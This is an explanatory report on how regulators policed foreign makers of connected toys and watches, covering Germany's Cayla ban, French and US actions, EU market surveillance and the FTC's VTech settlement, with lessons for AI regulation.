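# How regulators have policed overseas makers of connected devices, and what that predicts for AI rules

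## How a regulator can act against a company abroad

A connected device is a physical product, such as a toy, camera or watch, that sends data over the internet to servers elsewhere. Its maker, the company that designs or produces the device and puts its name on it, often has no office in the countries where people buy it. Privacy authorities, product safety agencies and telecoms regulators have been trying to police these companies for more than a decade. Germany banned a talking doll called Cayla in 2017, and in early 2018 the Hong Kong toy maker VTech settled with the US government under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence face much the same difficulty, because a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the AI models that the rest of the world uses. For a regulator in Brussels, for example, both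 OpenAI and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek are foreign companies.

A regulator's ability to act against a foreign company depends more on whether the company has a local foothold than on the wording of the law. A local foothold can be a subsidiary, an importer, staff, money or a named representative inside the regulator's territory.

### Legal reach and the power to compel

Many laws cover companies outside the country that passed them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company anywhere in the world if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to make someone obey, is much narrower. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), a study for the board of European privacy authorities, traces the limit to the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Permanent Court of International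 Justice held that a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to conduct abroad, but may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. So a French inspector who wants to search an office in Shenzhen needs China's permission, even if the company has invited the inspector in.

Fines are also hard to enforce abroad, because courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. A French court once threatened Yahoo with daily penalties over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. In 2006 a US federal appeals court thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce such a penalty. Kastlová concludes that US courts would very probably refuse to enforce European privacy fines for the same reason. Courts are more willing to enforce payments that compensate someone. In 2001 an Arizona court recognised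 a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000, which a securities regulator had charged a man for the cost of investigating his fraud.

Kastlová's study grew out of a Dutch case. In *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a penalty against a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers. The site had not appointed a representative in the EU, as the GDPR required. A company that breaks this rule is likely to have nobody in the EU to pay the fine, and the authority wanted to know how to collect from Locatefamily.com, which Kastlová treats as a US company. She concluded that if a company has assets in the EU, the authority can go after those under local law. If it has no establishment or assets there and won't pay voluntarily, the authority might pass the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection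 agency, or point the people affected towards a claim for damages.

The legal scholar Dan Svantesson calls rules that are this hard to enforce "bark jurisdiction". He still sees some use in them, because companies care about their reputations. That seems right for a well-known brand but doubtful for a seller of unbranded cameras.

A similar directory fared quite differently in Canada. *411Numbers ceases practice of removing information for a fee* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2019) concerns the operator of more than a dozen websites that listed names, addresses and phone numbers, including numbers people had kept out of the phone book. One complainant was a judge who feared for his family's safety. 411Numbers was a Hong Kong company with servers in the United States and Sweden. It got its Canadian data from three foreign firms and argued that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

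Canada's private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, covers a foreign organisation if its activities have a "real and substantial" connection to Canada. Relevant factors include where the activity takes place, where the profits go and where the parties live. In this case, the company easily met the test because its owner, who was also its only employee, worked from his home in Quebec, and the revenue flowed to Canada.

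The connection test was met, but the company still avoided the Office. A "Legal Advisor" replied to some emails, gave a phone number that didn't work and then stopped replying. Soon after the investigation began, the company moved its contact address from Quebec to a mail-forwarding service in Berlin, which sent the letters on to the owner in Quebec. The company responded to the complaint only after the Office wrote to the owner himself and mentioned its formal power to compel evidence. It eventually promised to remove unlisted numbers from all its websites, including those for other countries. If the owner had lived in Hong Kong, the Canadian websites might still have met the connection test, but the letter would have had very little effect.

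The Office had faced this situation before, with a US company that sold information about individuals, including their phone records (*Complaint under PIPEDA against Accusearch Inc., doing business as Abika.com*, 2009). It closed the file in 2005 because it could not compel American organisations to produce evidence. The law clinic behind the complaint went to court, and in February 2007 the Federal Court of Canada ruled that the Commissioner had jurisdiction to investigate, but the ruling gave the Office no new way to get documents from the United States. The documents came from the FTC, which was pursuing its own case against Accusearch and gave the Office a list of 668 entries for Canadian customers and later 800 pages of emails. In December 2007 a US court barred the company from selling phone records without consent and ordered it to give up $199,692.71. The Office issued its findings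 in July 2009.

Help of that kind is rare. Kastlová's (2026) *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* drew on answers from 18 privacy authorities, in Europe and in countries whose data protection the EU accepts as adequate. Half reported at most one formal case with a third-country authority in the past five years. Some can help only under certain conditions. France's authority needs a treaty before it can assist an investigation, Switzerland's needs a guarantee of help in return, and Canada's can share information only about conduct that would break a similar Canadian rule. Respondents repeatedly complained that they had no mechanism for enforcing their decisions abroad. Help is probably even harder to get in cases about toys, because most toys come from China, which is outside this group of countries.

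### From the factory to the child

A family in the Netherlands might buy a doll with a microphone and a loudspeaker, designed by a company in Shenzhen. The family sets it up with a phone app, and the child's questions go to a server that generates a reply.

Dutch authorities cannot reach an overseas maker that has no foothold in their jurisdiction, but EU law can treat a local company as the manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) governs market surveillance, the official checks on products already on sale or arriving at the border. Under it, a manufacturer can be anyone who has a product made and markets it under their own name. A Dutch toy chain that puts its label on a doll made in Shenzhen becomes the manufacturer, and inspectors can enter its head office.

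If the doll keeps its Chinese brand, the next company in the supply chain is the importer, which by definition is based in the EU. Toys and radio equipment are among the products that can be sold in the EU only if a person or firm there is responsible for them. This can be an EU manufacturer, the importer or an authorised representative whom the maker has appointed in writing. If there is none of these, the duty falls on the warehouse firm that stores and dispatches the goods. Whoever is responsible must give the authorities the technical documents on request and make sure that faults are corrected.

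This seems to work tolerably well for goods in ordinary shops. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)63* (2025) reports that national authorities' own checks found no such company named on 7% of products and wrong details on another 5%. Most authorities also found that these companies usually replied when contacted. The system works less well for direct online sales. In 2023, authorities from 11 countries examined 215 online offers from sellers outside the EU and asked who in the EU was responsible. They got a name in 43% of cases, but when they wrote to the companies named, only about a third confirmed that they were responsible. That left 31 compliant offers, or 14%.

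A customs officer can stop the doll, but only if the officer knows which parcel to open. Customs declarations do not name the responsible company, so officers can check for one only by inspecting the goods. The European Commission judged that this gap "basically prevents any effective enforcement" of the rule at the border.

A regulator can act against a shop in Utrecht and, in principle, against an online marketplace. Under the 2019 regulation, online services must cooperate when an authority asks for help with a dangerous product sold through them. But they do not count as responsible companies, and 14 of the 108 authorities in the Commission's survey specifically said they needed a bigger role.

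The companion app reaches the family's phone separately, through Apple's or Google's app store. Both companies have European subsidiaries, so a regulator can contact them even if the maker never answers. The server may be in China or in a European data centre that belongs to a large cloud company, and the regulator can put pressure on the host only in the second case. A doll that runs on an AI model also depends on the model's provider, the company that develops the model and offers it to others. Retailers, app stores, customs offices and cloud hosts are gatekeepers, meaning third parties that the product has to pass through to reach its users.

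Once a connected doll is in a child's bedroom, no gatekeeper controls it. EU law distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops the sale of goods still in the supply chain, from a recall, which tries to get goods back from buyers. A seller that has not kept its customers' addresses can do little more than advertise a recall and hope buyers respond.

### The levers

A lever is a legal or commercial way for a regulator to make a company change or stop what it does. Each lever applies at a different point on the doll's route.

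- Sales ban: the regulator forbids the sale of the product in its territory, which binds local shops and importers and barely touches a website abroad.
- Customs refusal: border officers turn back or seize the goods on arrival.
- Approval before sale: the maker needs a certificate or licence before it can sell, so it has to come to the regulator.
- Fine or court order: a regulator or judge orders the company to pay or to change its conduct, and relies on a foothold, or on the company's wish to stay in the market, to get results.
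- Delisting: a shop or app store removes the product or app, which leaves copies already bought or installed in place.
- Network blocking: internet providers in the territory stop traffic to the company's servers, on the regulator's orders.
- Duty to appoint a representative: the law obliges the foreign company to name someone local who answers for it.
- Cooperation with the home regulator: an authority in the company's own country gathers evidence or takes the case.
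- Withdrawal by a supplier: a company whose service the product needs, such as a cloud host or an AI provider, cuts the maker off, whether or not a regulator has asked it to.

### Telling whether a measure worked

Any of these measures should be judged on whether supply in the territory stopped, whether the product or the company's conduct changed, whether anyone paid a penalty, and whether the effect lasted. One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. A company can pay a fine and carry on as before, or it can pay nothing, leave the market and return later under another brand name. 411Numbers changed its conduct and paid no penalty. Whether the change lasted is less clear, because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada classed the matter as "conditionally resolved" based on promises with deadlines of up to 90 days.

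A product's disappearance from shops does not show that the regulator caused it. Toys often sell for only a season or two, and small makers go bankrupt or bring out a new model. A retailer may also drop a product after bad press, before any regulator has acted. The useful evidence is the date of the order compared with the date of the disappearance, the company's stated reason for withdrawing the product, and whether it also disappeared from countries where nobody acted against it.

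In the Canadian directory case, the evidence that the regulator caused the company's changes is stronger for some changes than for others. 411Numbers at first demanded copies of a passport, a driving licence and a utility bill from people who wanted their details removed. It cut this to a utility bill in September 2015, after Quebec's own privacy commission stepped in, so that change can't be credited to the federal Office. The company dropped its fee for fast removal in May 2016, while the federal complaint was open but almost three years before the findings were published. It may not have thought the fee worth defending, since by its own estimates it had handled about 350 paid requests on its Canadian websites at no more than $14.99 each, or a little over $5,000 in all. The evidence is strongest for the websites covering Portugal, Switzerland, and Central and South America, which the company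 shut down in response to a recommendation in the Office's preliminary report.

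## Germany's ban on the Cayla doll and later product checks

In the Canadian directory case, the company responded only after the regulator wrote to its owner in Quebec. Germany could ban the doll My Friend Cayla in February 2017 without an answer from anyone abroad, because the law bans a type of object and the distributor and shops that stocked the doll were in Germany.

### The doll and the companies behind it

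Cayla was a doll with a microphone and a loudspeaker, made for children of four and over. A parent connected it by Bluetooth to an app on a phone or tablet, and the app sent the child's words over the internet to a server that turned speech into text. The app could then look up an answer on Wikipedia or, for the weather, on Weather Underground, and the doll spoke the reply. For small talk, it used a stock of ready-made sentences. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), the speech server belonged to Nuance Communications, an American company that also worked on identifying people by their voices. Nuance reserved the right to use the data it received for practically any purpose.

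The Bluetooth link was the more alarming problem. The council had hired Bouvet, a Scandinavian consultancy, to test the doll with ordinary phones and tablets. In *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), Bouvet reported that any phone searching for nearby devices would find "Top Toy Cayla" and treat it as a hands-free headset. A stranger could connect without a password, a special app or access to the doll, as long as it was on and not connected to another phone. In the open, a phone could connect for the first time from up to 13 metres away and reconnect from up to 20. A double-glazed window cut the distance for a first connection to about one metre, but once the phone had connected, the tester could follow a conversation indoors from ten metres outside.

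Bouvet thought the maker could easily have fixed the problem by requiring someone to press a button on the doll during pairing or type in a random code. Hello Barbie, a rival doll from Mattel that Bouvet also tested, recorded only while the child held down a button.

It was less clear who was responsible for all this. The Norwegian Consumer Council described the maker, Genesis, as a Los Angeles company, but the French privacy regulator later addressed its letters to Genesis Industries Limited in Hong Kong. The user agreement also named ToyQuest, which reserved the right to collect names from the phone's address book, though Bouvet did not see the app do so. This hardly mattered in Germany, because a distributor called Vivid supplied the doll there, as it did in Britain, France, Austria, Switzerland and Ireland.

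### From the tests to the ban

The council published its findings in December 2016, as consumer groups in Europe and the United States filed complaints with their national authorities. BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, announced the campaign in *EU & US consumer take action against flawed connected toys* (2016). Some shops reacted faster than the authorities. DataEthics.eu, a Danish website, reported that shops in Belgium and the Netherlands took Cayla off their shelves the day the news came out, while one of Denmark's biggest toy chains still stocked it on 9 December.

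In Germany, a law student named Stefan Hessel argued in the online legal journal *JurPC* that the doll might already be illegal. According to the law firm Spirit Legal, he concluded that Cayla met all the conditions for an illegal eavesdropping device under section 90 of the Telecommunications Act. The Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and other networks, enforces this section. On 17 February 2017, a little over ten weeks after the Norwegian tests came out, it announced that Cayla was illegal in Germany.

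### What section 90 required

The rule began as a 1986 law against *Minispione* (mini-spies), cigarette lighters and ballpoint pens with a microphone and radio transmitter inside. In *§ 90 TKG*, a lawyer's analysis of the Cayla case, Schwenke (2017) explains that people rarely notice a hidden microphone, and prosecutors can rarely prove afterwards who was listening. Parliament therefore banned the devices themselves, making it an offence to make, sell, import or even possess one. The penalty was up to two years in prison or a fine. A seller or importer who was only careless could face up to a year.

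The ban applies only to transmitters, an important limit noted in *Mit Schirm, Charme und Kamera*, by Möllers, Vogelgesang, Hessel and colleagues. A pen with a hidden camera is banned if it sends its pictures by radio, but not if it saves them to a memory card. Cayla sent sound by Bluetooth, so it met this requirement.

To be banned, a device must also look like some other object or be hidden inside an everyday one. Oddly, this means a bare bug is legal until somebody builds it into something. What counts as a disguise depends on what people expect, and expectations change. Mobile phones are legal because everybody knows they can record and transmit. In 2017 people did not expect this of dolls, and a child was especially unlikely to. Schwenke said that dolls did not usually contain listening equipment "at least at present".

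The disguise, or the way the device works, must also make it particularly suited to listening to private speech or taking pictures without the person noticing. Genesis could have pointed to Cayla's necklace, which was supposed to light up whenever the microphone was on. Schwenke did not think this was enough. Users could turn the light off in the app, and it never came on with some Android phones. He thought even a reliable light would be inadequate, because the doll's clothes could cover the necklace and children are used to toys that blink.

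Schwenke gave no weight to the doll's Bluetooth flaw. He reasoned that an outsider with programming skills could hijack almost any smart device, so counting such attacks would make nearly all such devices illegal. He argued that a defect should count only if an average user could exploit it without further effort. That standard is sensible, but Bouvet's tests suggest that Cayla's flaw met it, because an ordinary phone could connect to the doll without extra software. The agency, unlike Schwenke, treated an unprotected wireless connection as part of the danger.

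The last condition, that the device be "intended" for secret listening, caused the most argument. Parliament added the word in 2012, and according to the explanatory notes, the ban should cover only devices with no acceptable purpose, whose evident function was spying. On that reading, Cayla should have been legal, because it entertained children and answered their questions. The law firm CMS concluded in *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* that the agency did not follow this narrow view and treated the possibility of secret recording as sufficient.

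Schwenke defended the broad reading, as did Möllers and colleagues. Both argued that if a useful function were an excuse, any maker could add one. A seller could describe a pen camera as a pocket scanner for documents, and the ban would be worthless. They also argued that hiding a recording function in an ordinary object shows what the device is for. The current version of the rule, now in section 8 of a separate data protection law for telecoms and digital services, also supports the broad reading. In the unofficial translation in DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG*, a device counts as intended for secret recording in particular where the function "is not clearly recognisable to the affected person" during normal use.

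The agency could therefore decide the case by examining the doll. It didn't have to find a child whom a stranger had overheard, or show that Nuance had misused a recording, because the law treats the device itself as a danger. It didn't need anything from Genesis either, because every shop with a Cayla in stock possessed an illegal transmitter, whatever a company in Los Angeles or Hong Kong said about it.

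Martin Lips, the agency's head of market surveillance, said in the Bundesnetzagentur podcast episode *Was, wenn der Teddy explodiert?* (2025) that his staff normally go to the manufacturer first to give it a chance to correct the fault, and ban sales only as a last resort. Cayla might have been correctable too. Schwenke thought the doll would have stayed legal with a button or wake word to start the microphone and a clearer warning light that nobody could switch off.

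### Distributors, parents and the promised lawsuit

The Bundesnetzagentur (2017) said it had already worked with distributors to take the first toys off the market. Owning the doll was an offence, and the agency urged parents to destroy it. But it did not ask distributors to identify buyers and said it had no plans to. It planned no proceedings against parents and left the question of criminal liability to prosecutors.

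The agency could have gone further, as it had in April 2016 against more than 70 sellers of hidden cameras. In that case, as Möllers and colleagues describe, it first had the platforms delete the offers and then contacted both sellers and buyers, who had to destroy the devices. It presumably saw parents who bought a doll differently from people who bought a spy camera. Because of this restraint, the agency could not tell how many Caylas stayed in use. Parents who complied also lost out. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the ban in *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017) but complained that buyers were "left empty-handed" and would struggle to get compensation.

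The Star reported that the distributor denied the doll was an "espionage device" and said its lawyers would challenge the ban in court. There is no sign that a court ever ruled on the ban. CMS discussed it at length almost a year later without mentioning a lawsuit. A lawsuit may not have been worth the money, since large shops had been dropping the doll for weeks before the ban.

That timing also makes it hard to say how much the ban affected sales. EPIC (2017), an American privacy group, reported in January that Walmart, Toys "R" Us and stores across Europe had already pulled Cayla and its sister product, the i-Que talking robot. Bad publicity seems to have been a major reason the doll left the shelves, and Cayla dated from 2014 in any case. The ban clearly added legal certainty, because German shops could no longer keep selling the doll or bring it back when the headlines faded.

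### The same doll in France and the United States

Unlike Germany, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, dealt directly with the maker. It examined the toys online in January and November 2017, after a consumer association raised concerns, and sent a questionnaire to Genesis in Hong Kong. According to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*, the CNIL found that the toys' poor security violated the privacy of children and the people around them, and that Genesis had not told users how it processed their data. The CNIL gave the company two months to comply and published the notice on 4 December 2017.

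Such a notice is a warning. The law firm CMS's *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018) explains that a company that complies in time faces no sanction. A company that does not comply can be fined, and by then the GDPR had raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Collecting such a fine from a company in Hong Kong would have been difficult.

Genesis, however, answered the notice. IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, reported that the company had dealt with several of the issues raised and that the CNIL had run further checks on its answers. The regulator then concluded that using the toys no longer involved data processing covered by the French data protection act, and closed the case. A timeline in CNIL's *Bilan d'activité 2018* dates the closure to 20 July 2018.

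A letter to a foreign maker can work, at least when the maker still has distributors in Europe and a new privacy law with large fines has just come into force. But the finding that data processing had stopped covered only the app and the server. A doll bought in 2015 would presumably still have shown up as an open headset on a neighbour's phone, because pairing never involved either of them. The German approach at least covered those dolls, even if the agency left it to parents to act on it. The French case also took 18 months from the first inspection to its end, and nobody paid anything.

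In the United States, EPIC and three other groups asked the FTC to act against Genesis. Their grounds, according to Fairplay's *Internet-Connected Toys Are Spying on Kids, Threatening Their Privacy and Security* (2016), were that the toys collected children's personal information in breach of COPPA and of the rules against unfair and deceptive practices. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the FTC confirmed on 10 January 2017 that it was reviewing the complaint. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, also began asking Genesis and Nuance about their use of data. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against Genesis, but the American shops had dropped the toys within weeks of the complaint.

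### Watches with a listening function

In November 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur used section 90 again, this time to ban the sale and possession of a whole class of products, children's smartwatches with a listening function. Many children's smartwatches had a SIM card and a companion app that let a parent make the watch call a phone without the child noticing and listen to its surroundings. CMS reports that, according to the agency's investigation, parents had used the function to listen in on lessons. On 20 November TLfDI (2017), Thuringia's state data protection office, appealed to parents to destroy the watches.

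The legal case against the watches was stronger than the one against Cayla. The watches' makers had deliberately built in secret listening, so there was little dispute about what "intended" meant. The person listening was usually the parent who had bought the watch.

A watch without the listening function remained legal. The agency published notes on its website for several product groups, and it required only that smartwatches not be able to record and transmit sound or pictures unnoticed. A factory in Shenzhen could meet that requirement by changing its software and keep selling in Germany. The agency was stricter about a toy car with a camera and did not accept a light on the car as a sufficient warning.

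In 2017 the Norwegian Consumer Council tested children's watches. Before going public, it passed its findings to the Norwegian privacy authority, which told the importers and makers so that they could fix the flaws. The makers then said they had fixed some of them. The council also found that some of the apps had no terms and conditions.

### Whether the method scales

Cayla was easier for regulators to act against than most connected products. The doll had a German distributor and was sold in ordinary toy shops. A consumer organisation had paid for the tests, a student had done the legal analysis, and the doll fell under a law against microphones hidden in everyday objects such as cigarette lighters.

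The law has turned out to be narrower than the agency hoped. In its November guidance, the Bundesnetzagentur (2024) told consumers that a smart everyday product is illegal if it can record people without their noticing and send the recording by wi-fi or Bluetooth. It mentioned robot vacuum cleaners, smart glasses and pet feeders among the products that could be illegal under this test. The agency had more or less dropped the requirement that the device be disguised.

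A German retailer went to court after the agency banned his pet feeder in October 2024 because its camera was recognisable only from close up and its microphone was invisible. He could have kept selling the feeder by sticking a fluorescent symbol of a camera and microphone on each one, but he refused. On 22 December 2025 the Administrative Court of Cologne suspended the ban. According to heise online's *Cologne Court*, the judges held that an object can be banned under this rule only if, as a whole, it looks like something with no recording function at all. They said this kind of pet feeder looks more like a robot than a bowl, and anyone who recognises it as a pet feeder expects it to have a surveillance function. The order is provisional and the agency could appeal, but the court thought the retailer would probably win the main case.

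Cayla would probably still fail this test, since it looked like any other doll. The i-Que robot had the same open Bluetooth connection, but a court might judge it more leniently, because the Cologne judges counted the feeder's likeness to a robot in its favour. That would be a poor result for a rule meant to protect children from eavesdropping. The rule may also weaken as talking toys become familiar, because it is harder to call a teddy bear a disguise once everybody assumes it can listen. These toys include ones with AI chatbots, which some American lawmakers moved to ban in 2026.

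European product law avoids this difficulty because it covers whether a device is safe and secure, regardless of what it looks like. In an early case from February 2019, the European Commission published a recall of the ENOX Safe-KID-One, a children's watch with GPS. Iceland had reported it through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, which shares each country's findings with the others. The watch's app exchanged data with its server unencrypted, and the server gave out data without checking who requested it. An attacker could look up where a child had been, change the stored phone numbers or make the watch call any number they chose. ENOX, which disputed the findings, was a German company, so regulators could easily reach it.

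The alert's legal basis was weaker. It relied on the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which applies to almost anything that transmits by radio. The directive's clause on protecting personal data took effect only for products that the Commission named in a further act, and in 2019 the Commission had not yet named any. It later did so in a regulation that has applied since 1 August 2025. Devices that can connect to the internet, directly or through a phone, must now protect networks and personal data, and those that handle payments must protect against fraud. The privacy requirement also covers toys, childcare equipment and wearables that process personal data, even if they never go online. A maker that follows the European standards written for these rules can generally declare its own compliance. Otherwise, an independent testing body must examine the product. A doll like Cayla would now be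 illegal across the EU for its open Bluetooth connection alone.

Since 2021, toys and radio equipment sold in the EU have needed a responsible company inside the Union, so that someone answers when an authority finds such a doll. A similar duty has covered most other consumer products since December 2024. The EU's AI Act also requires foreign providers of general-purpose AI models to appoint an authorised representative. The Commission's poor results with direct online sales match Germany's. In 2024 the Bundesnetzagentur checked products on platforms outside the EU, partly by placing test orders, and asked the responsible companies for compliance documents. It reported that almost all the products were deficient, including drones without any conformity documents and illegal jammers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025).

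In 2025, with a market surveillance staff of nearly 100, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) counted 7.7 million items affected by deficiencies. More than five million of these belonged to 1,266 types of equipment that it found on sale online, and the platforms removed the offers after the agency notified them. Checks in ordinary shops found about another 1.9 million, with 58% of nearly 2,100 types failing. That failure rate does not apply to the whole market, because the agency picks products that it considers risky.

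Customs officers reported 8,202 suspect consignments to the agency in 2025, up from 5,005 in 2024 (the agency's first figure for 2024 was about 5,500). It refused entry to about 89% of them. That percentage is a better measure of how well officers spot bad parcels than of how many faulty goods get through, since nobody knows how many were in parcels that no officer reported. The refused goods came to about 359,000 items, less than 5% of the total. In 2024 the agency stopped 406,000 items in fewer consignments, so the average blocked shipment has become smaller. This would be expected if more buyers order directly from sellers abroad, and it makes border checks more expensive per item.

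Most of the faults behind these numbers have nothing to do with spying. The formal faults the agency mentions are missing details of the responsible company and a missing CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The more serious faults are mainly about interference with other equipment. In one case, the agency found that inverters for solar batteries exceeded the limits and could have disrupted nearby home routers. It asked the manufacturer to fix them, and the manufacturer stopped making and selling that type. The agency's summary of 2025 mentions no product that failed the new security rules, which had then applied for only five months. An inspector can spot a missing mark from a photograph in an online shop, but to find an open Bluetooth connection, someone has to buy the toy and try it, as Bouvet did.

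Outright bans are a small part of the agency's work. In 2024, its checks in shops led to 28 sales bans and 872 requests for corrective action. Some bans are general orders, which bind every seller in Germany at once. The contents list of one issue of Bundesnetzagentur's official gazette, *Amtsblatt* (2026), includes two such orders, each against a single device, so a maker abroad can respond with a new model number.

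The EU's alert system lists certain smartwatches as unfit for sale because they claim to measure blood sugar but only simulate the reading. The Bundesnetzagentur found the same models for sale again in 2025 and reported them to the platforms.

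## The American settlement with VTech

Germany's ban on the Cayla doll gave the Bundesnetzagentur power over the doll but not over the servers behind it. In November 2015 an intruder copied data about children and their parents from the servers of VTech, a Hong Kong company that sells tablets, watches and toy laptops for young children. In January 2018 VTech settled with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agreeing to pay $650,000 and accept 20 years of audits. It was the FTC's first children's privacy case about internet-connected toys.

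### The breach of November 2015

VTech's devices depended on an online platform called Learning Lodge, where parents opened accounts and downloaded games and e-books. One of the apps, Kid Connect, let a child exchange texts, photos and voice messages with people a parent had approved. To register, parents gave their name, home address, email address, a password and a secret question, along with the child's name, birth date and gender.

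*Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children's information* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2018) gives the fullest account of the intrusion. The intruder began with SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website so that the database carries them out. Although this is one of the best-known attacks, VTech did not regularly test for such weaknesses. He then found working passwords for the live system in a test environment and used an administrator's account to move between systems until he reached customer data. VTech had planned to install an intrusion detection system but had not yet done so.

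The company learned of the breach from a journalist's email on 23 November, 11 days after the intruder first got in. It emailed customers on 27 November and took Learning Lodge, Kid Connect and 13 websites offline on 29 November.

VTech stored parents' names, addresses and secret answers in readable text. It encrypted the children's photos and voice recordings, but the intruder also reached a database that held the decryption keys. The FTC (2018) noted in a post for businesses that VTech had linked children's records to their parents', so the intruder could have matched a child's photo to a home address. Gizmodo reported that he downloaded about 190 gigabytes of photos.

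By then about 2.25 million American parents had registered nearly 3 million children on Learning Lodge, and 638,000 of the children had Kid Connect accounts. Another 130,000 American children had accounts on Planet VTech, a gaming and chat website. In Canada the breach affected over 316,000 children and 237,000 adults. Worldwide, VTech (2018) counted almost 6.4 million child profiles on Learning Lodge, about 45% of them American.

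The intruder seems to have done little with the data. He told a reporter about the breach and shared some of the data as proof, and VTech understood that he only wanted to expose its poor security. British police arrested a 21-year-old man from Bracknell in December 2015 and gave him a formal caution the following November. VTech called the breach a "well-planned attack" by a skilled hacker, but the Canadian findings suggest that a less skilled hacker could have done it.

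### The American claims

On 8 January 2018 the US Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, sued VTech Electronics Limited and its Illinois-based subsidiary, VTech Electronics North America, in federal court in Chicago. The department filed a stipulated order the same day, which is a court order whose terms both sides have already agreed to.

COPPA can cover a company based in Hong Kong. The FTC's COPPA Rule, which implements the law, defines an operator as anyone who runs a commercial website or online service that collects users' personal information, including in trade between the United States and foreign countries. The service must also be directed to children under 13, or the operator must know that it is collecting their data.

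VTech's privacy policy described its online services as intended for adults. According to the law firm WilmerHale, this did not help the company because VTech generally marketed the devices for ages three to nine, the FTC considered Kid Connect an app mainly for children, and VTech had collected the child's birth date in at least some cases.

The complaint made four main claims:

- No proper notice: section 312.4 of the COPPA Rule requires a clear privacy policy, with a link wherever the service collects children's data, and a notice sent directly to parents. Kid Connect lacked links in the required places, and VTech sent no direct notice.
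- No verifiable consent: section 312.5 requires a parent's consent before a service collects a child's data. VTech had no adequate way of checking that the person opening an account was a parent and not a child.
- Weak security: section 312.8 requires reasonable procedures to protect children's data. The FTC said that VTech had no overall security programme, had not properly separated its test systems from its live ones, had not tested for common attacks and could not detect an intruder or notice data leaving its network.
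- A false statement about encryption: section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. VTech's policy said that it would "in most cases" encrypt the details parents submitted while they were being sent, but according to the FTC (2018), the company encrypted none of them.

VTech called the notice and consent faults technical and said it had designed Kid Connect so that parents knew what it would collect. It had a point, since a parent had to set up the account and approve each contact. But that defence does not address the claim about the security failure that exposed the children's photos.

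No judge ruled on any of this. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they conceded the court's jurisdiction "only for purposes of this action". The case therefore sets no precedent for using COPPA against a toy maker that has no American office and refuses to cooperate.

### The terms

The papers filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018) set out the terms. Each VTech company was liable for the whole $650,000, so the government could have collected all of it from the American one. It didn't need to, because the companies' lawyers already held the money for payment. The government later settled a COPPA case with Apitor, a Chinese toy maker, and agreed to suspend the penalty because the company could not pay.

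The penalty comes to about $1.02 for each American Kid Connect account. It comes to about 22 cents for each American child registered on Learning Lodge, the figure in The Register's *VTech hack fallout* (2018). The FTC could seek up to $40,654 per violation. If each Kid Connect account counted as one violation, the maximum would have been about $26 billion, which no court would have imposed.

Tom Pahl, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency had considered the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. Ability to pay can hardly explain such a low penalty. Wikipedia's *VTech* gives the group's revenue for the 2014 financial year as $1.9 billion, so the penalty equalled about three hours of sales.

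The other terms were more demanding. The order permanently bars the companies from breaking the COPPA Rule and from misrepresenting how they protect data. They must run a written security programme, put a named employee in charge of it and require their service providers to protect the data. An independent assessor must examine the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. For ten years the companies must also tell the FTC about any merger, sale or new subsidiary that could affect their duties, which makes it harder to escape the order by reorganising. FTC staff may pose as customers to check that they comply.

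Just under 26 months passed between the first intrusion and the filing of the order. A child who was six at the time of the breach was about eight by then, and VTech had long since repaired and reopened its main services.

### Why VTech settled

VTech (2018) described the settlement as ending a dispute over "long-resolved issues" and admitted no violation. In its notes for customers, it said it wanted to concentrate on its toys and not let a legal process over two-year-old events drag on. It did not say how much its American business influenced the decision, so that influence has to be inferred.

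VTech probably settled mainly because it had an American subsidiary. Courthouse News lists VTech offices in Illinois, Hong Kong and British Columbia. If VTech had fought the case and lost, an American court could have collected the penalty from the Illinois company without asking a court in Hong Kong for help. Genesis, the maker of Cayla, had much less to lose in Germany, where Vivid distributed the doll.

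VTech also had a large American market to protect. Almost half of its registered children were in the United States. That share is only a rough guide to sales, because one toy can have several profiles and some toys have none, but a company with so many users in one country is unlikely to leave it over $650,000. In April 2016, during the investigation, VTech bought LeapFrog, an American maker of learning toys, which gave it even more reason to stay on good terms with the FTC.

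VTech also had its reputation with parents to protect. According to its *Letter to Shareholders* (2016), Learning Lodge was offline for several weeks "during the key holiday period", and a trial would have brought the photos and home addresses back into the news. VTech was also facing a customer's lawsuit in the same Chicago court, and the *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2015) named both the American subsidiary and the parent company in Hong Kong. Settling without an admission gave the plaintiffs less to use against VTech.

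Settling was also cheap. VTech said it had invested heavily in security and COPPA compliance long before the agreement, so it had presumably already done much of what the order required. A company that still had to rebuild its systems might have fought harder.

### Cooperation between three regulators

The Canadian commissioner and the FTC investigated in parallel and published their results on the same day. Jacqueline Connor, the FTC's lead lawyer, said that each office had shared information from its own investigation (quoted in Hulefeld, *FTC, OPC, PCPD collaborate on connected-toy enforcement*).

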